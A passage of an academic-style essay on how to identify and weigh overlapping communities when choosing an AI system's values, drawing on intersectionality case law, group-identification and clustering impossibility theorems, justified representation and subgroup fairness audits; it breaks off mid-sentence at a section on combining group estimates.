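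A community's common belief can differ from the average of what its members privately think. Suppose most members of a church have stopped objecting to divorce, but each assumes that the rest still object. They would go on behaving as if the church opposed divorce, even though a private survey would show that most of them don't. Social scientists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. A developer who represented the common belief would help to preserve a norm that most members no longer accept, while one who represented the average private view would describe a church that its own members would not recognise.

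This test includes people who can observe one another's reactions. It leaves out people who agree in private but keep quiet because of censorship or social pressure, and they may be the ones who most need to be noticed. The test is also hard to apply because it is difficult to find out what people believe about other people's beliefs. Platforms instead use friendships, declared memberships and reactions to posts, so the engineers who choose the data and the algorithm largely decide who belongs. Weyl and colleagues warn against taking the resulting communities at face value.

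### Where social circles cross

All of these tests can place one person in several communities. In 1908, the German sociologist Georg Simmel made this overlap central to his account of modern life, describing both society and personal identity as an intersection of social circles. According to Spykman's *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, the old corporation demanded a person's exclusive loyalty and absorbed his whole personality, whereas a modern association involves only one side of him and leaves him free to join others. Spykman adds that these associations cut across the family, the locality and the nation.

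Simmel's circles work like coordinates that together locate a person. If we know that someone lives in Carmarthen, learning that she lives in Wales adds nothing. But learning that a nurse is also Catholic or speaks Welsh does narrow down who she could be, because being a nurse implies neither. The more circles she belongs to, the less likely it is that anyone else belongs to exactly the same ones.

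Members of a group also bring their ties to other groups into it, as Weyl and colleagues stress in their account of Simmel. Welsh speakers include Catholics, atheists, nurses and farmers, and may divide along any of those lines. The groups a person belongs to may also disagree with each other. In Spykman's summary, someone who belongs to a single group has a certainty that gives way to wavering when they belong to several. For example, a nurse's church and her professional body might give her different guidance on assisted dying.

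A developer who describes a person by only one of the groups she belongs to misses part of her social position. This does little harm when people in that group mostly face the same situation. But sometimes what happens to people depends on the combination of groups they belong to, and looking at any one group won't reveal it.

### The women General Motors did not hire

*Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examined how American courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women sued the company over its seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. When it laid off workers by seniority in a later recession, every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job.

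The court found no sex discrimination because the company had employed women, all of them white, before 1964. It then dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race discrimination suit against the same company. The plaintiffs replied that their claim was not purely about race, but the court refused to let them combine the two grounds into what it called a "super-remedy". Crenshaw concluded that, under this approach, the law protected Black women only as far as their experience coincided with that of white women or Black men.

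General Motors had employed white women for years but had refused to hire Black women. Neither a count of women nor a count of Black workers would have isolated the excluded group, because the first would have included white women and the second would have included Black men.

In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, a Black woman alleged that her employer discriminated by race and sex in promotions. Between 1976 and 1979, Black women held at most 2.2 per cent of first-level supervisory posts and white men held over 70 per cent. The court refused to let her represent all the women at the company because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman and not simply as a woman. That left her with statistics on Black women alone, which the court narrowed further to the Black women it considered qualified. The court reasoned that even if Black women's share of supervisory posts should have matched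 their share of all jobs, promoting two of them would have closed the gap, and it declined to find discrimination in so small a shortfall.

The General Motors plaintiffs lost because a court would not treat Black women as a group, and Moore lost because another court would not let a Black woman represent any larger group. Dividing people into non-overlapping groups, including one for Black women, would have corrected only the first mistake. Crenshaw wanted Black women to be able to bring claims as Black women and also to represent women and Black workers generally, which requires overlapping groups. She acknowledges that some courts had held that the law did protect Black women.

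### Doubts about groups as actors

Recognising more groups also risks listing names that do not correspond to anything capable of holding a position. In *Ethnicity without Groups*, Brubaker (2004) uses *groupism* to mean the habit of treating ethnic groups, nations and races as bounded units that have interests and can act on them. He regards a category as, at best, a potential basis for a group. Members of a group in the full sense recognise one another, communicate, feel solidarity and can act together. How far the people in a category do so varies with time and place.

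Brubaker's example is Kosovo in 1998, where the small and ill-equipped Kosovo Liberation Army stepped up attacks on Serb police to provoke reprisals. The reprisals fell mainly on civilians and sharply increased solidarity among Kosovo's Albanians and among its Serbs. Some of that solidarity already existed from earlier conflicts, but Brubaker argues that the violence hardened the two sides into opposed groups.

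Brubaker also points out that the main actors in most ethnic conflicts are organisations. The Kurdistan Workers' Party claims to speak for the Kurds of Turkey, but the officers, resources and policy belong to the party. A developer who consulted it about Kurdish values would learn what the party's leaders think. Brubaker accepts that race and ethnicity are real and powerful, but he thinks they can shape people's lives through laws, habits and ways of classifying without a unified group behind each label.

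Seyla Benhabib made a related objection in *The Claims of Culture* (2002), rejecting the assumption that cultures are clearly bounded wholes, each belonging to one population, which an observer could describe without controversy. Outsiders tend to see unity where the people inside a culture are arguing over what it means. Benhabib allowed special arrangements for cultural groups, provided that people identify themselves as members, rather than being assigned automatically by birth, and are free to leave. These conditions would move power from a community's spokesmen to the people they claim to represent.

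In *Identity and Violence* (2006), Amartya Sen argued against the idea that one affiliation overrides all the others. A person can be a Muslim, a Bangladeshi, a socialist and a lover of poetry, and can reason about which of these matters in a given situation. Sen criticised British policy for dealing with citizens mainly through their religions, which gave clergy a political authority that their congregations had not necessarily granted them. On his view, a developer who assigned each person to a "main" community would be making a choice that belongs to that person.

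But people can lose protection when nobody names their group, as the General Motors plaintiffs did. Young adds that it is foolish to deny that groups are real, and that they matter to their members even when others oppress them. Refusing to name groups also benefits some people more than others. Crenshaw observes that a white man who alleges reverse discrimination typically relies on a combination of race and sex too, since his employer has treated white women and Black men fairly. She found no case in which a court rejected such a claim for combining race and sex.

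Both sides can be right, because protecting people requires different evidence from speaking for them. To show that General Motors had wronged Black women, it was enough to show that the company had treated them alike, whether or not they felt solidarity or agreed about anything. To say what Black women *value*, you would need evidence that they agree, an honest account of how they differ, or a spokesperson they accept. A developer may therefore need a long list of categories when checking whether a model treats anyone badly, and a stricter test when deciding which groups have a position to represent.

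### Whether the subdividing ever stops

The court in *DeGraffenreid* feared that recognising Black women as a protected class would lead to new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". George Sher, whom Young quotes, similarly objected that there are as many groups as combinations of people, so singling out racial and sexual groups is favouritism. Simmel's coordinates seem to confirm the worry, because with enough circles each person has a unique combination, and a list of communities becomes a list of individuals.

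Young replies that Sher has confused social groups with aggregates. One can combine attributes without limit, but few combinations correspond to an identity or a way of life. Left-handed Catholic nurses who drive Fords, for example, are an aggregate. This reply rules out most combinations, but it relies too heavily on shared identity. The women at General Motors would have had the same grievance even if they had never met or thought of themselves as a group.

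Whether people form a distinct community can depend as much on what has happened to them as on how they see themselves. Shoe size is a poor basis for a community in Wales because nothing there depends on it. But Sen imagines a bureaucracy that makes size-eight shoes almost impossible to find. People who need that size would then share a predicament and might have good reason to organise.

This points to a workable rule, which is to subdivide a group when doing so explains something that the larger group does not. Dividing the women at General Motors by race explains which of them the company had refused to hire before 1964. Dividing the Black women again by eye colour would presumably explain nothing more. The rule doesn't require anyone to list every possible combination of traits in advance, and the plaintiffs had asked the court to consider only one, Black women.

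*Moore* shows a weakness in the rule. Each subdivision leaves fewer people, so a difference has to be larger before statistics can detect it. A developer who demanded statistical evidence would stop subdividing before identifying small communities, because they had too few members to study. Testimony or documents might provide the missing evidence. For example, a written policy of never promoting Black women would prove discrimination even in a firm that employed only three of them.

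Another approach is to keep the list open to challenge. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) accepts that AI systems have to simplify, but he objects to what he calls *ontological flattening*, in which designers turn a contested idea into a fixed category, lose the disagreement about it, and give the people affected no real way to contest the result. In one project he discusses, participants reduced 634 concepts about public spaces to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The researchers then used majority voting to turn judgments on several criteria into preferences between pairs of images. "Neutral" answers remained common, and Mushkani suggests that some may have expressed ambiguity or disagreement that a forced choice would conceal.

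Mushkani accepts simplification if designers limit its scope, document their reasons, record alternatives and dissent, and let affected people seek a revision. Under these conditions, Black women could ask for recognition on a list of communities even if nobody had foreseen the request, though someone would have to rule on it. His argument is largely conceptual, supported by 11 expert interviews and three related studies of streets and public spaces, so it doesn't establish that such a procedure would work.

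The regress objection shows that no list of communities is complete, but lists are not all equally arbitrary, since some divisions explain what happens to people and others don't. A developer who recorded only individuals would still face the problem. A list of General Motors employees by name, with no mention of race or sex, would have hidden the pattern as thoroughly as a list of women.

### Overlapping communities in *Prosocial Media*

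Weyl and colleagues accept unlimited subdivision in their formal model. A community is any recognised subset of users, and a user may belong to many. They assume that the collection of communities is *closed under intersection*, which means that the people in any overlap between communities also form a community, even if the overlap contains only one person. If a platform starts with Welsh speakers, Catholics and nurses, this assumption adds Welsh-speaking Catholics, Welsh-speaking nurses, Catholic nurses, and people who are all three. That makes seven communities if none of the overlaps is empty.

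A model built from categories of race and sex would avoid both courts' mistakes, because Black women would automatically be a community and would still belong to the larger communities of Black people and women.

Common knowledge gives the assumption some support. Anything that is common knowledge among all Welsh speakers or among all nurses is also common knowledge among nurses who speak Welsh, so people in an overlap share at least as much common knowledge as the members of either larger group. But they may not know who the others in the overlap are, and they may have no concerns that are theirs alone. By Brubaker's standard, many of these overlaps would be categories and not groups.

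Membership comes in degrees, which the model represents with two weights. A person's *standing* is how the community regards her relative to its other members, and the higher it is, the more her beliefs affect the community's. Her *devotion* is how important the community is to her relative to her other communities, and the higher it is, the more the community's beliefs affect hers. A respected priest who has privately lost interest in the Church would have high standing and low devotion, and a recent convert might have the reverse.

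Weyl and colleagues assume that a community's belief in a piece of content rises when any member's belief rises. If all members believe it to the same degree, the community tends to believe it to that degree too. Disagreement tends to pull the community's belief below the members' average, because the least convinced members limit what is common knowledge. If half the members are certain of a claim and half reject it, the community's belief is below the average of 0.5. They also assume that a split between a community's main subgroups, of which they expect between two and seven, lowers its belief more than the same amount of disagreement scattered among its members. The choice of main subgroups can therefore change what the community counts as believing.

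The platform would use all this to decide what each person sees. The share of her attention that a post *m* receives is proportional to

λ(p)ψ(m; p) + Σ d(c; p) λ(c) ψ(m; c)

where the sum runs over every community *c* to which person *p* belongs. The score ψ is high if a post interests a community and either unites it or represents one side of a division within it, and there is a similar score for how the post bears on the person's own mix of memberships. Devotion is *d*, and λ is the weight that the platform gives to a person or community.

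Suppose a woman's devotion is 0.7 to Welsh speakers and 0.3 to nurses, and every λ is 1. This example leaves out her personal score and the overlap between the two communities. A post that scores 0.8 among Welsh speakers and 0.2 among nurses gets 0.62, and a second post with those scores reversed gets 0.38. If the nurses' λ rises to 3, the totals become 0.74 and 0.86, so the second post moves ahead although her devotion has not changed.

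A community can raise its λ by paying or accepting advertisements. Weyl and colleagues propose support for communities that can't yet afford this, but in their design money would still affect how much a community counts. That may suit a subscription service, but would be hard to defend as a way of choosing an AI system's values.

Most of the overlaps would also involve communities that are listed but inactive. Before a community becomes active, the platform must detect it, someone must come forward as administrator and be accepted by the platform as its legitimate representative, and enough members must agree to take part. A city's government can fill this role, but a movement such as #MeToo has no obvious representative, so it might stay inactive on a register until someone claimed it. Members could vote to replace an administrator, though the threshold would be high enough to discourage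 passing complaints. Brubaker's worry about organisations that claim to speak for a people applies here, and the platform would decide which claims to accept. Someone who belonged to no community would have to express an interest in at least one before receiving or contributing any content that got attention.

Weyl and colleagues say they are not trying to present a fully consistent mathematical model, and their formal statement leaves several of these decisions open. They give no exact formula for a community's belief and no test for telling a real community from a chance cluster of accounts. They also say they do not specify how to normalise standing (put it on a common scale).

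That last gap matters for double counting. A person's devotion to a community is relative to her other communities, so a developer could make her devotion across all of them add up to one and use it as a membership weight, the share of her that belongs to each group. But devotion governs a community's influence on her. Her influence on the community depends on her standing, which is relative to its other members, and the formal statement doesn't cap her total standing across communities. This may be tolerable on a platform that ranks posts separately for each user, but a developer who wanted a single set of values would have to combine the communities' beliefs. If every community had equal weight, closure under intersection would raise the number of positions that the Welsh-speaking Catholic nurse helps shape from three to seven, while the Catholic shopkeeper who speaks only English would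 still help shape one.

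## What theorems show about drawing group boundaries

In *Prosocial Media*, a platform's engineers and algorithms largely decide who belongs to a community. A developer could instead ask the people concerned, or search their answers for groups. Economists and computer scientists have studied both options by writing down conditions that a sensible rule should meet and proving which rules, if any, meet them all. These proofs show which conditions are incompatible, and so what a developer has to give up, but they don't establish which communities exist.

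### Membership decided by opinion

Some institutions need an official list of members. If Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples, someone has to determine who is a Sikh, and Israel's Law of Return requires a decision about who is a Jew. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who is a J?"*, treat such cases as a problem of combining opinions. Each person in a society names everyone she considers a member of the group, and may or may not name herself. A rule then turns these lists into one official list. Kasher and Rubinstein propose five conditions for the rule:

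- *Consensus*: a person whom everyone names is a member, and a person whom nobody names is not.
- *Symmetry*: two people get the same result if they hold matching opinions and others hold matching opinions about them.
- *Monotonicity*: a member does not lose her place because one more person comes to regard her as a member, and an outsider does not gain one by losing support.
- *Independence*: whether a person is a member depends only on opinions about her and on who else is a member.
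- *The liberal principle*: the official list can't be empty if anyone considers herself a member, and can't include everyone if anyone considers herself an outsider.

The only rule that meets all five conditions is self-identification, under which the members are exactly the people who name themselves as members. This is surprising because the liberal principle applies only when the list would otherwise be empty or include everyone.

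Suppose Anna, Bryn and Carys are deciding who counts as a Welsh speaker, and a rule leaves Carys out although she names herself. By monotonicity, she is still out if we remove any support she had from the others. Suppose the rule then admits only Anna. In a second case, Anna names only herself, Carys names only herself and Bryn names nobody. Consensus keeps Bryn out. Symmetry requires the same result for Anna and Carys, because their positions match. The rule can't leave both out, because the list would be empty although two people had named themselves, so it must admit both. But in both cases only Carys names Carys, Anna is a member and Bryn is not. Independence therefore requires the same result for Carys each time, yet the rule excludes her in the first case and admits her in the second. A similar argument works for larger societies, and for someone whom a rule admits against her will.

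*On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"* proves that three of the five conditions are enough, though Kasher and Rubinstein thought all five were necessary. They also present one of their examples, a rule for a society with an odd number of people, as breaking only consensus, when it breaks the liberal principle too. The rule accepts everyone's description of herself if an odd number of people claim membership and reverses everyone's if the number is even. If nobody claims membership, the number is zero, which is even, so the rule admits everybody.

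Kasher and Rubinstein also warn against reading the theorem as an endorsement of self-identification. Dictatorship is the only voting method that meets the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's theorem, but that theorem does not support dictatorship. Someone who objects to self-identification in a particular case can use Kasher and Rubinstein's theorem to identify which condition they reject. Kasher had earlier proposed a rule that breaks the liberal principle. The rule starts with the people whom everyone accepts, adds anyone whom an accepted member names, and repeats this until nobody new qualifies. Kasher and Rubinstein suggest that fairness may call for self-determination in political groups but not in professions. This seems right, since people don't become nurses just by saying that they are nurses.

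A small change to the problem is to assume that everyone agrees some people are members and some are not, and that the official list has to reflect this. Independence means that a person's result depends only on opinions about her, not on who else is a member. *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem* (Saporiti, 2011) restates the result that, under this assumption, any method must be dictatorial or violate either consensus or independence. Under a dictatorship, one fixed person's list always becomes the official list.

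Majority voting fails in this setting. If Anna names herself and Bryn, Bryn names Anna and Carys, and Carys names Bryn and herself, then each gets two votes and all three are admitted, although each of them thinks somebody is an outsider. Self-identification fails too, because each might name only herself, and all three would again be admitted. A dictator's list avoids the problem only because one person's opinions are consistent with each other.

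A developer can usually avoid this result by not requiring that anyone be left out. When places are limited, as on a committee of fixed size, it makes sense to drop independence and compare candidates with one another.

Another theorem in the same paper is closer to the question of what counts as a separate group. Each person divides the whole society into groups, and a rule combines these divisions into one. The rule must put two people together if everyone does, and its decision about any two people may depend only on opinions about whether those two belong together. Every rule that meets both conditions is an oligarchy, in which two people share a group only if every member of some fixed set of people puts them together.

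Majority voting doesn't always produce a partition. Suppose Anna puts all three people in one group, Bryn separates Carys from the other two, and Carys separates Anna from the other two. Majorities put Anna with Bryn and Bryn with Carys, but keep Anna and Carys apart. An oligarchy that includes everyone is consistent and treats people equally. But any one person could separate any two others, so a large society would break into fragments. A developer could instead merge people whenever majorities connect them in a chain. Anna and Carys would then be in the same community partly because of what people think about Bryn.

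### Requiring other people's consent

Some rules give other people a limited say in who is a member. The best known are the consent rules in *Between liberalism and democracy* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2003), which use two quotas. As described in *How hard is it to control a group?* (Yang and Dimitrov, 2016), a person who claims membership gets it if at least *s* people, including herself, consider her a member. A person who denies membership stays out if at least *t* people, including herself, consider her an outsider. If the quota is not met, the result goes against her view. When both quotas are 1, the rule is self-identification.

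Suppose Carys learned Welsh as an adult and calls herself a Welsh speaker, but Anna and Bryn don't think she is one. Bryn grew up with the language and thinks he has lost it, but Anna and Carys still count him as a speaker. All three agree about Anna.

| Quota for a claim (*s*) | Quota for a denial (*t*) | Official Welsh speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Anna, Carys |
| 2 | 1 | Anna |
| 1 | 2 | Anna, Bryn, Carys |
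| 2 | 2 | Anna, Bryn |

The same opinions produce four different communities. Accepting every claim does little harm if a developer only wants to know who would use a Welsh-language assistant. A developer choosing people to speak for Welsh speakers might reasonably ask for some support from others. Enrolling Bryn against his will seems harder to justify, which is a reason to keep *t* at 1.

In a society of *n* people, Samet and Schmeidler require the quotas *s* and *t* to add up to no more than *n* + 2. Without this limit, gaining a supporter can cause someone to lose membership. Suppose both quotas are 3 in the three-person society, and Bryn and one other person say that Bryn is not a Welsh speaker. Two denials are one short of the quota, so he is in the group. If he then changes his mind and claims membership, he has only two supporters, including himself, so he is out.

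Samet and Schmeidler's 1998 draft uses the same quota for claims and denials of membership, which amounts to giving people extra votes on their own cases. Among 101 people, a quota of 1 gives a person 101 votes about herself, while the other 100 people get one vote each. A quota of 26 gives her 51 votes, and a quota of 51 gives her one, which is ordinary majority rule.

The draft also examines the idea that a community's members should decide who belongs. One definition of this idea requires that the official list not change when outsiders change their minds about insiders. If the rule must also be monotonic, treat claims and denials alike, and judge each person only by opinions about her, then self-identification is again the only possible rule, so a community can't vet newcomers collectively. Kasher's rule allows vetting, but only because opinions about Anna can determine whether her opinion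 of Carys counts.

Asking for consent also gives people a reason to manipulate the process. Yang and Dimitrov consider an organiser who wants certain people admitted and can add participants, remove them or divide them up. None of these methods works under self-identification. If a claim needs at least one other supporter, adding participants can work, but removing them can't as long as *t* is 1. Working out whom to add is computationally hard in general, but manageable when the organiser wants only a few people admitted. On a platform where anyone can open several accounts, this difficulty would offer little protection.

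### Deciding about several groups at once

Lists of communities usually include several groups. Cho and Ju (2017), in *Multinary group identification*, study rules that put each person in exactly one of three or more groups. Having more than two groups creates a problem for consent rules, because if Carys says she is Welsh and too few people agree, the rule still has to class her as English or Polish. Cho and Ju require that membership of a group depend only on whom people place in that group, that people's names make no difference, and that nobody's result be fixed in advance. Only self-identification meets all three conditions when there are at least three people.

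The result assumes a partition, in which each person belongs to exactly one group. Cho and Ju point out that without this assumption, the result no longer holds and versions of the consent rules become available again. A developer whose listed communities overlap therefore can't cite this theorem to show that self-identification is the only fair rule.

When communities overlap, majority votes on who belongs to them can be inconsistent. Suppose three people are judging whether Carys is a Welsh-speaking Catholic. One thinks she is both, another thinks she speaks Welsh but isn't Catholic, and the third thinks the reverse. A majority says she speaks Welsh and a majority says she is Catholic, but only one of the three thinks she is both. Alan Miller, in *Group Identification*, requires that the result be the same whether people are asked about a combined group or about each of its parts separately.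 His conditions lead to rules under which one fixed opinion settles each person's membership. Self-identification is the only such rule that doesn't favour particular people by name. A platform that recognised every overlap between communities, as *Prosocial Media* proposes, would avoid the inconsistency if people declared their own memberships, but might not if it put them to a vote.

Membership can also come in fractions. In *Fractional Group Identification*, Cho and Park (2017) describe rules that give a person's own opinion a weight *w* and divide the remaining weight equally among everyone else's opinions. If *w* is one half and Carys calls herself Welsh while Anna and Bryn call her English, she is half Welsh and half English. Her fractions always add up to one. But each participant must still assign each person to a single group, so the fractions reflect disagreement about Carys. If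 she feels equally Welsh and English, she cannot say so, and under pure self-identification (*w* = 1) she would belong wholly to whichever group she named.

### Groups found in data

All these rules require people to know one another well enough to judge who belongs in which group. The participants in OpenAI's international consultation could hardly have sorted one another into communities. A developer can instead look for groups in people's answers. A *clustering* method starts with a distance between every two people, such as the number of questions on which they disagree, and returns a partition. The consultation platform Polis finds opinion groups by clustering people's votes on short statements.

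In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), Jon Kleinberg proposed three conditions for a method that sorts people into groups based on the distances between them. *Scale invariance* means that multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged. *Richness* means that every way of dividing people into groups can result from some set of distances. *Consistency* means that the groups stay the same if people in the same group move closer together and people in different groups move further apart. Kleinberg proved that no method meets all three conditions.

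By richness, some set of distances puts everyone in a group of one, and another set puts everyone together. Multiplying every distance in the second set by the same large enough number makes each one greater than the corresponding distance in the first. By scale invariance, everyone is still together. But increasing the distances in the first set can produce these same distances, and consistency then requires that everyone stay in a group of one. The same distances would have to produce two different partitions, so no method can satisfy all three conditions.

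Any two of the conditions can hold together. Suppose a method puts people in the same group if they are within some cut-off distance of each other, directly or through a chain of other people. A fixed cut-off, such as five disagreements, violates scale invariance. Choosing the cut-off so that there are always four groups violates richness.

Setting the cut-off at half the largest distance between any two people violates consistency. For example, suppose Anna and Bryn disagree on 6 questions, and each disagrees with Carys on 10. The cut-off is 5, so all three are in separate communities. If Carys then changes her answers so that she disagrees with each of them on 20, the cut-off rises to 10, and Anna and Bryn become one community although neither has changed an answer.

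Kleinberg's theorem thus rules out a method that suits every purpose without requiring its user to make any choices. For a fixed purpose, giving up one of the theorem's conditions may matter little. If everyone answers the same questionnaire, the number of disagreements has a clear meaning, so scale invariance matters little. If a developer can afford exactly four panels, it doesn't need a method that can produce five groups. *Towards Continuous Consistency Axiom* (2022) records that Kleinberg himself defined a version of richness for a fixed number of groups.

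Others blame the consistency condition. Suppose a method puts all Welsh speakers in one group. Northern speakers then grow closer to one another, and so do southern speakers, while the distance between north and south stays the same. Consistency requires the method to keep them all in one group, even though there are now clearly two. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) attributes the contradiction to the fact that such changes can create new groups inside an old one. According to *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022), the conflict disappears if the method may split a group after such a change and is never required to put each person in a separate group.

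A method could also return a tree of nested groups instead of a single partition. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) shows that counterparts of all three conditions are compatible for such trees. Welsh speakers could appear as one group at one level and as northern and southern groups at the level below. The tree describes them better than either partition alone, but a developer who wants to give each community equal weight still has to choose a level.

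Algorithms can also find groups from friendships, messages and other ties, but similar limits apply. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) proves a version of Kleinberg's theorem for networks. In *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2017), Peel, Larremore and Clauset assumed that a hidden set of groups had generated a network and asked how well algorithms could recover those groups. Every algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so one that does better on some networks must do worse on others. They also showed that different sets of groups can generate the same network, in which case the ties alone can't determine which set is correct.

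Their best-known example is a university karate club with 34 members that split in two after a dispute. Researchers often test algorithms by checking whether they recover the two factions. But the friendships also fit a division between a few well-connected members and everyone else. Either division could be useful, depending on whether the goal is to predict the split or find the club's leaders.

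Some algorithms can still be better than others at finding language communities, because the algorithms are equal only when averaged over every conceivable problem, including networks unlike any that people form. But the developer has to specify what kind of group to look for.

In practice, too, the choice of ties affects which groups are found. In *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025) looked for coordinated groups on Twitter/X by connecting users who had, for example, shared the same retweets, hashtags or links. They missed some groups when they used only one kind of action, and others when they combined all the actions into one network. When they analysed the kinds of action jointly but kept them distinct, they recovered nearly all the groups that the separate analyses had found, and some more. Finding more groups helps when looking for coordination,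 but a developer who gave each group equal weight would also give weight to temporary campaigns.

*Link Fraction Mixed Membership Reveals Community Diversity in Aggregated Social Networks* (Adel, Bokányi and colleagues, 2026) uses family, work and school ties among all 17 million residents of the Netherlands, combined into about 3,000 neighbourhoods or 400 municipalities. An ordinary algorithm would assign each area to one community, which can hide its ties to others. Adel and colleagues instead calculate what share of an area's ties lead to each community, and find that highly urban areas have especially diverse connections. They point out that these are shares of ties, not people, so residents with many ties count for more. The shares also cannot distinguish an area whose residents come from two communities from one whose residents belong to one community and have many ties to another.

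### Protecting groups that nobody has listed

Some voting rules protect groups without anyone having to identify them. In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2017), Aziz, Brill and colleagues consider a vote in which each person approves any number of candidates and the rule chooses a fixed number of winners. The candidates could also be statements about how an AI system should behave.

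Suppose 100 people vote on which five statements to adopt. Sixty approve the same five statements, twenty approve only a statement about answering in Welsh, and the other twenty approve only one about respecting religious practice. Choosing the five most popular statements would leave forty people with none they approve. But five statements for 100 people is one for every twenty, so each group of twenty has a reasonable claim to one.

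*Justified representation* makes this precise. If *n* people choose *k* statements, any set of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve the same statement must include someone who approves something on the final list. Here *n*/*k* is 20, so a list that leaves out either set of twenty breaks the rule.

A simple procedure always satisfies this condition. It chooses the statement with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats with the people who remain. In the example, this picks one of the majority's statements, then the other two, after which the last two places are free. To see why it always works, suppose twenty people who all approved some statement were still unrepresented at the end. Each of the five chosen statements must then have had at least twenty new supporters when it was chosen, or the procedure would have picked theirs instead. But those supporters would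 make up all 100 people, so there could not be another twenty.

Nobody has to decide whether Welsh speakers are one community or should be split by region, because relabelling the twenty people as two communities of ten would change nothing. The Welsh-speaking Catholic nurse also gets no extra vote for belonging to several communities, because the threshold is a number of people and the procedure sets her aside as soon as a statement she approves is chosen.

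The guarantee requires only that one member of the set approve something on the final list. If one of the twenty people who want answers in Welsh also likes a statement the majority chose, the list may contain nothing the other nineteen approve. Aziz and colleagues therefore also define a stronger version for larger sets with more in common. Under it, if sixty people all approve the same three statements, at least one of them must approve three statements on the final list.

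Both versions leave some people without a claim. In the example, nineteen people with a common view have no claim, however strongly they feel. Thirty Welsh speakers also have none if they divide equally among three statements and each group rejects the other two, because each statement then has only ten supporters. People can also lose their claim by being split across panels. Suppose a developer runs five separate panels of 100 people, each choosing five statements, and six people on each panel want answers in Welsh. Those six fall short of the threshold of twenty on every panel. If all 500 people chose 25 statements together, the threshold would still be twenty, and the thirty people who want answers in Welsh would reach it.

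People also need a statement to agree on, so whoever writes the statements has considerable power. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having a language model write statements based on participants' words and predict how much each participant would agree with them. In a trial with 100 people in the United States, the process produced five statements about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. The proof that this process represents sufficiently large sets of people assumes that the predictions are exact. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the guarantees to approximate answers from the model and to lists of statements with a limit on their total length. A model trained on little text by members of a small community may predict their opinions less accurately than other people's, and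 they could be the people the guarantee is meant to protect.

### Checking many overlapping subgroups

Justified representation helps to choose statements. A developer who already has a model faces a different problem, which is to check whether it serves some groups much worse than others. Suppose 400 people try an assistant, with 100 in each intersection cell formed by language and religion, and the assistant gives acceptable answers to everyone in two cells and to nobody in the others:

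| | Catholic | Not Catholic | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks Welsh | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Speaks no Welsh | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Column total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

An AI assistant could serve half of Welsh speakers and half of non-speakers, and half of Catholics and half of non-Catholics, yet serve no Welsh-speaking Catholics. Separate checks by language and religion would show no difference. Kearns, Neel and colleagues call this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). It resembles the exclusion of Black women at General Motors.

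They propose *subgroup fairness*, which applies the check to a large collection of subgroups that may overlap. For each subgroup, its share of the population times the gap between its rate of good outcomes and the overall rate must stay below some limit. Welsh speakers who aren't Catholic make up a quarter of the population, and their rate is 0 against an overall rate of 0.5. The product is 0.125, so the assistant fails under any lower limit.

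The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 cells if every attribute is specified, and 59,049 subgroups if any attribute may be ignored. Kearns and colleagues avoid checking subgroups one at a time by training an auditor, a second program that searches for the subgroup with the largest violation. The developer corrects the model after each search, and then the auditor searches again. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, though practical methods often do well enough.

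*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in a 2018 paper of that name, applies a similar idea to predictions. Suppose a reward model predicts a 70 per cent chance that a person will accept an answer. About 70 per cent of the people given that prediction should accept the answer, both overall and within every subgroup in the collection. Otherwise, the model could be accurate overall while overestimating acceptance among nurses and underestimating it among farmers.

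Overlaps do no harm in either method, because subgroups don't cast votes. The nurse may appear in hundreds of checks, but each only tests whether the model treats a set of people properly or predicts their responses accurately. Neither method determines whose values should prevail. A perfectly calibrated reward model might predict that 80 per cent of Catholic nurses will reject an answer, and the developer could still train the assistant to give that answer because most other people like it.

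Weighting by size can also hide failures in small groups. If the assistant gives acceptable answers to half of the population but to none of a community that makes up 1 per cent of it, the gap of 0.5 multiplied by the community's share of 0.01 is only 0.005, so the model would pass with a limit of 0.01. The weighting is partly a response to statistical uncertainty, since a handful of bad results may be chance, but it also lets a model pass when it fails a community completely, if that community is small enough.

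The developer still has to choose the collection of subgroups. It can't contain every possible set of people, because the people who received bad answers are one such set, and any imperfect model would fail. The developer has to limit it to subgroups that the recorded attributes can define reasonably simply. If nobody asked about language, an auditor who has only the other attributes can't search for Welsh speakers as such. The philosophical criteria for communities therefore still matter, because they bear on which attributes to record.

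One recent proposal for AI values does not use attributes. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Micha and colleagues train several reward models together, without knowing which rater gave which answer or which groups the raters belong to. They want the share of reward models that prefer one response over another to match the share of people who do. If 30 per cent of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, about 30 per cent of the reward models should too.

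This preserves minority opinions on each comparison, but it doesn't necessarily preserve the combinations of opinions that a community holds. Suppose half the raters want blunt answers with frequent religious references, and the other half want gentle answers with none. Suppose also that half the reward models in a collection favour blunt answers without religious references, and the other half favour gentle answers with frequent ones. The collection would match the split among raters exactly on each question, but no single reward model would match any rater on both.

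## How to count people who belong to several groups

A developer who has a list of groups and knows what their members think still has to combine those views into one result. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this, but it is correct only when each person belongs to exactly one group. Every way of adapting it to overlapping groups has a drawback.

### The formula for combining groups

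In a simplified form, Wu and Bodhwani write the formula as

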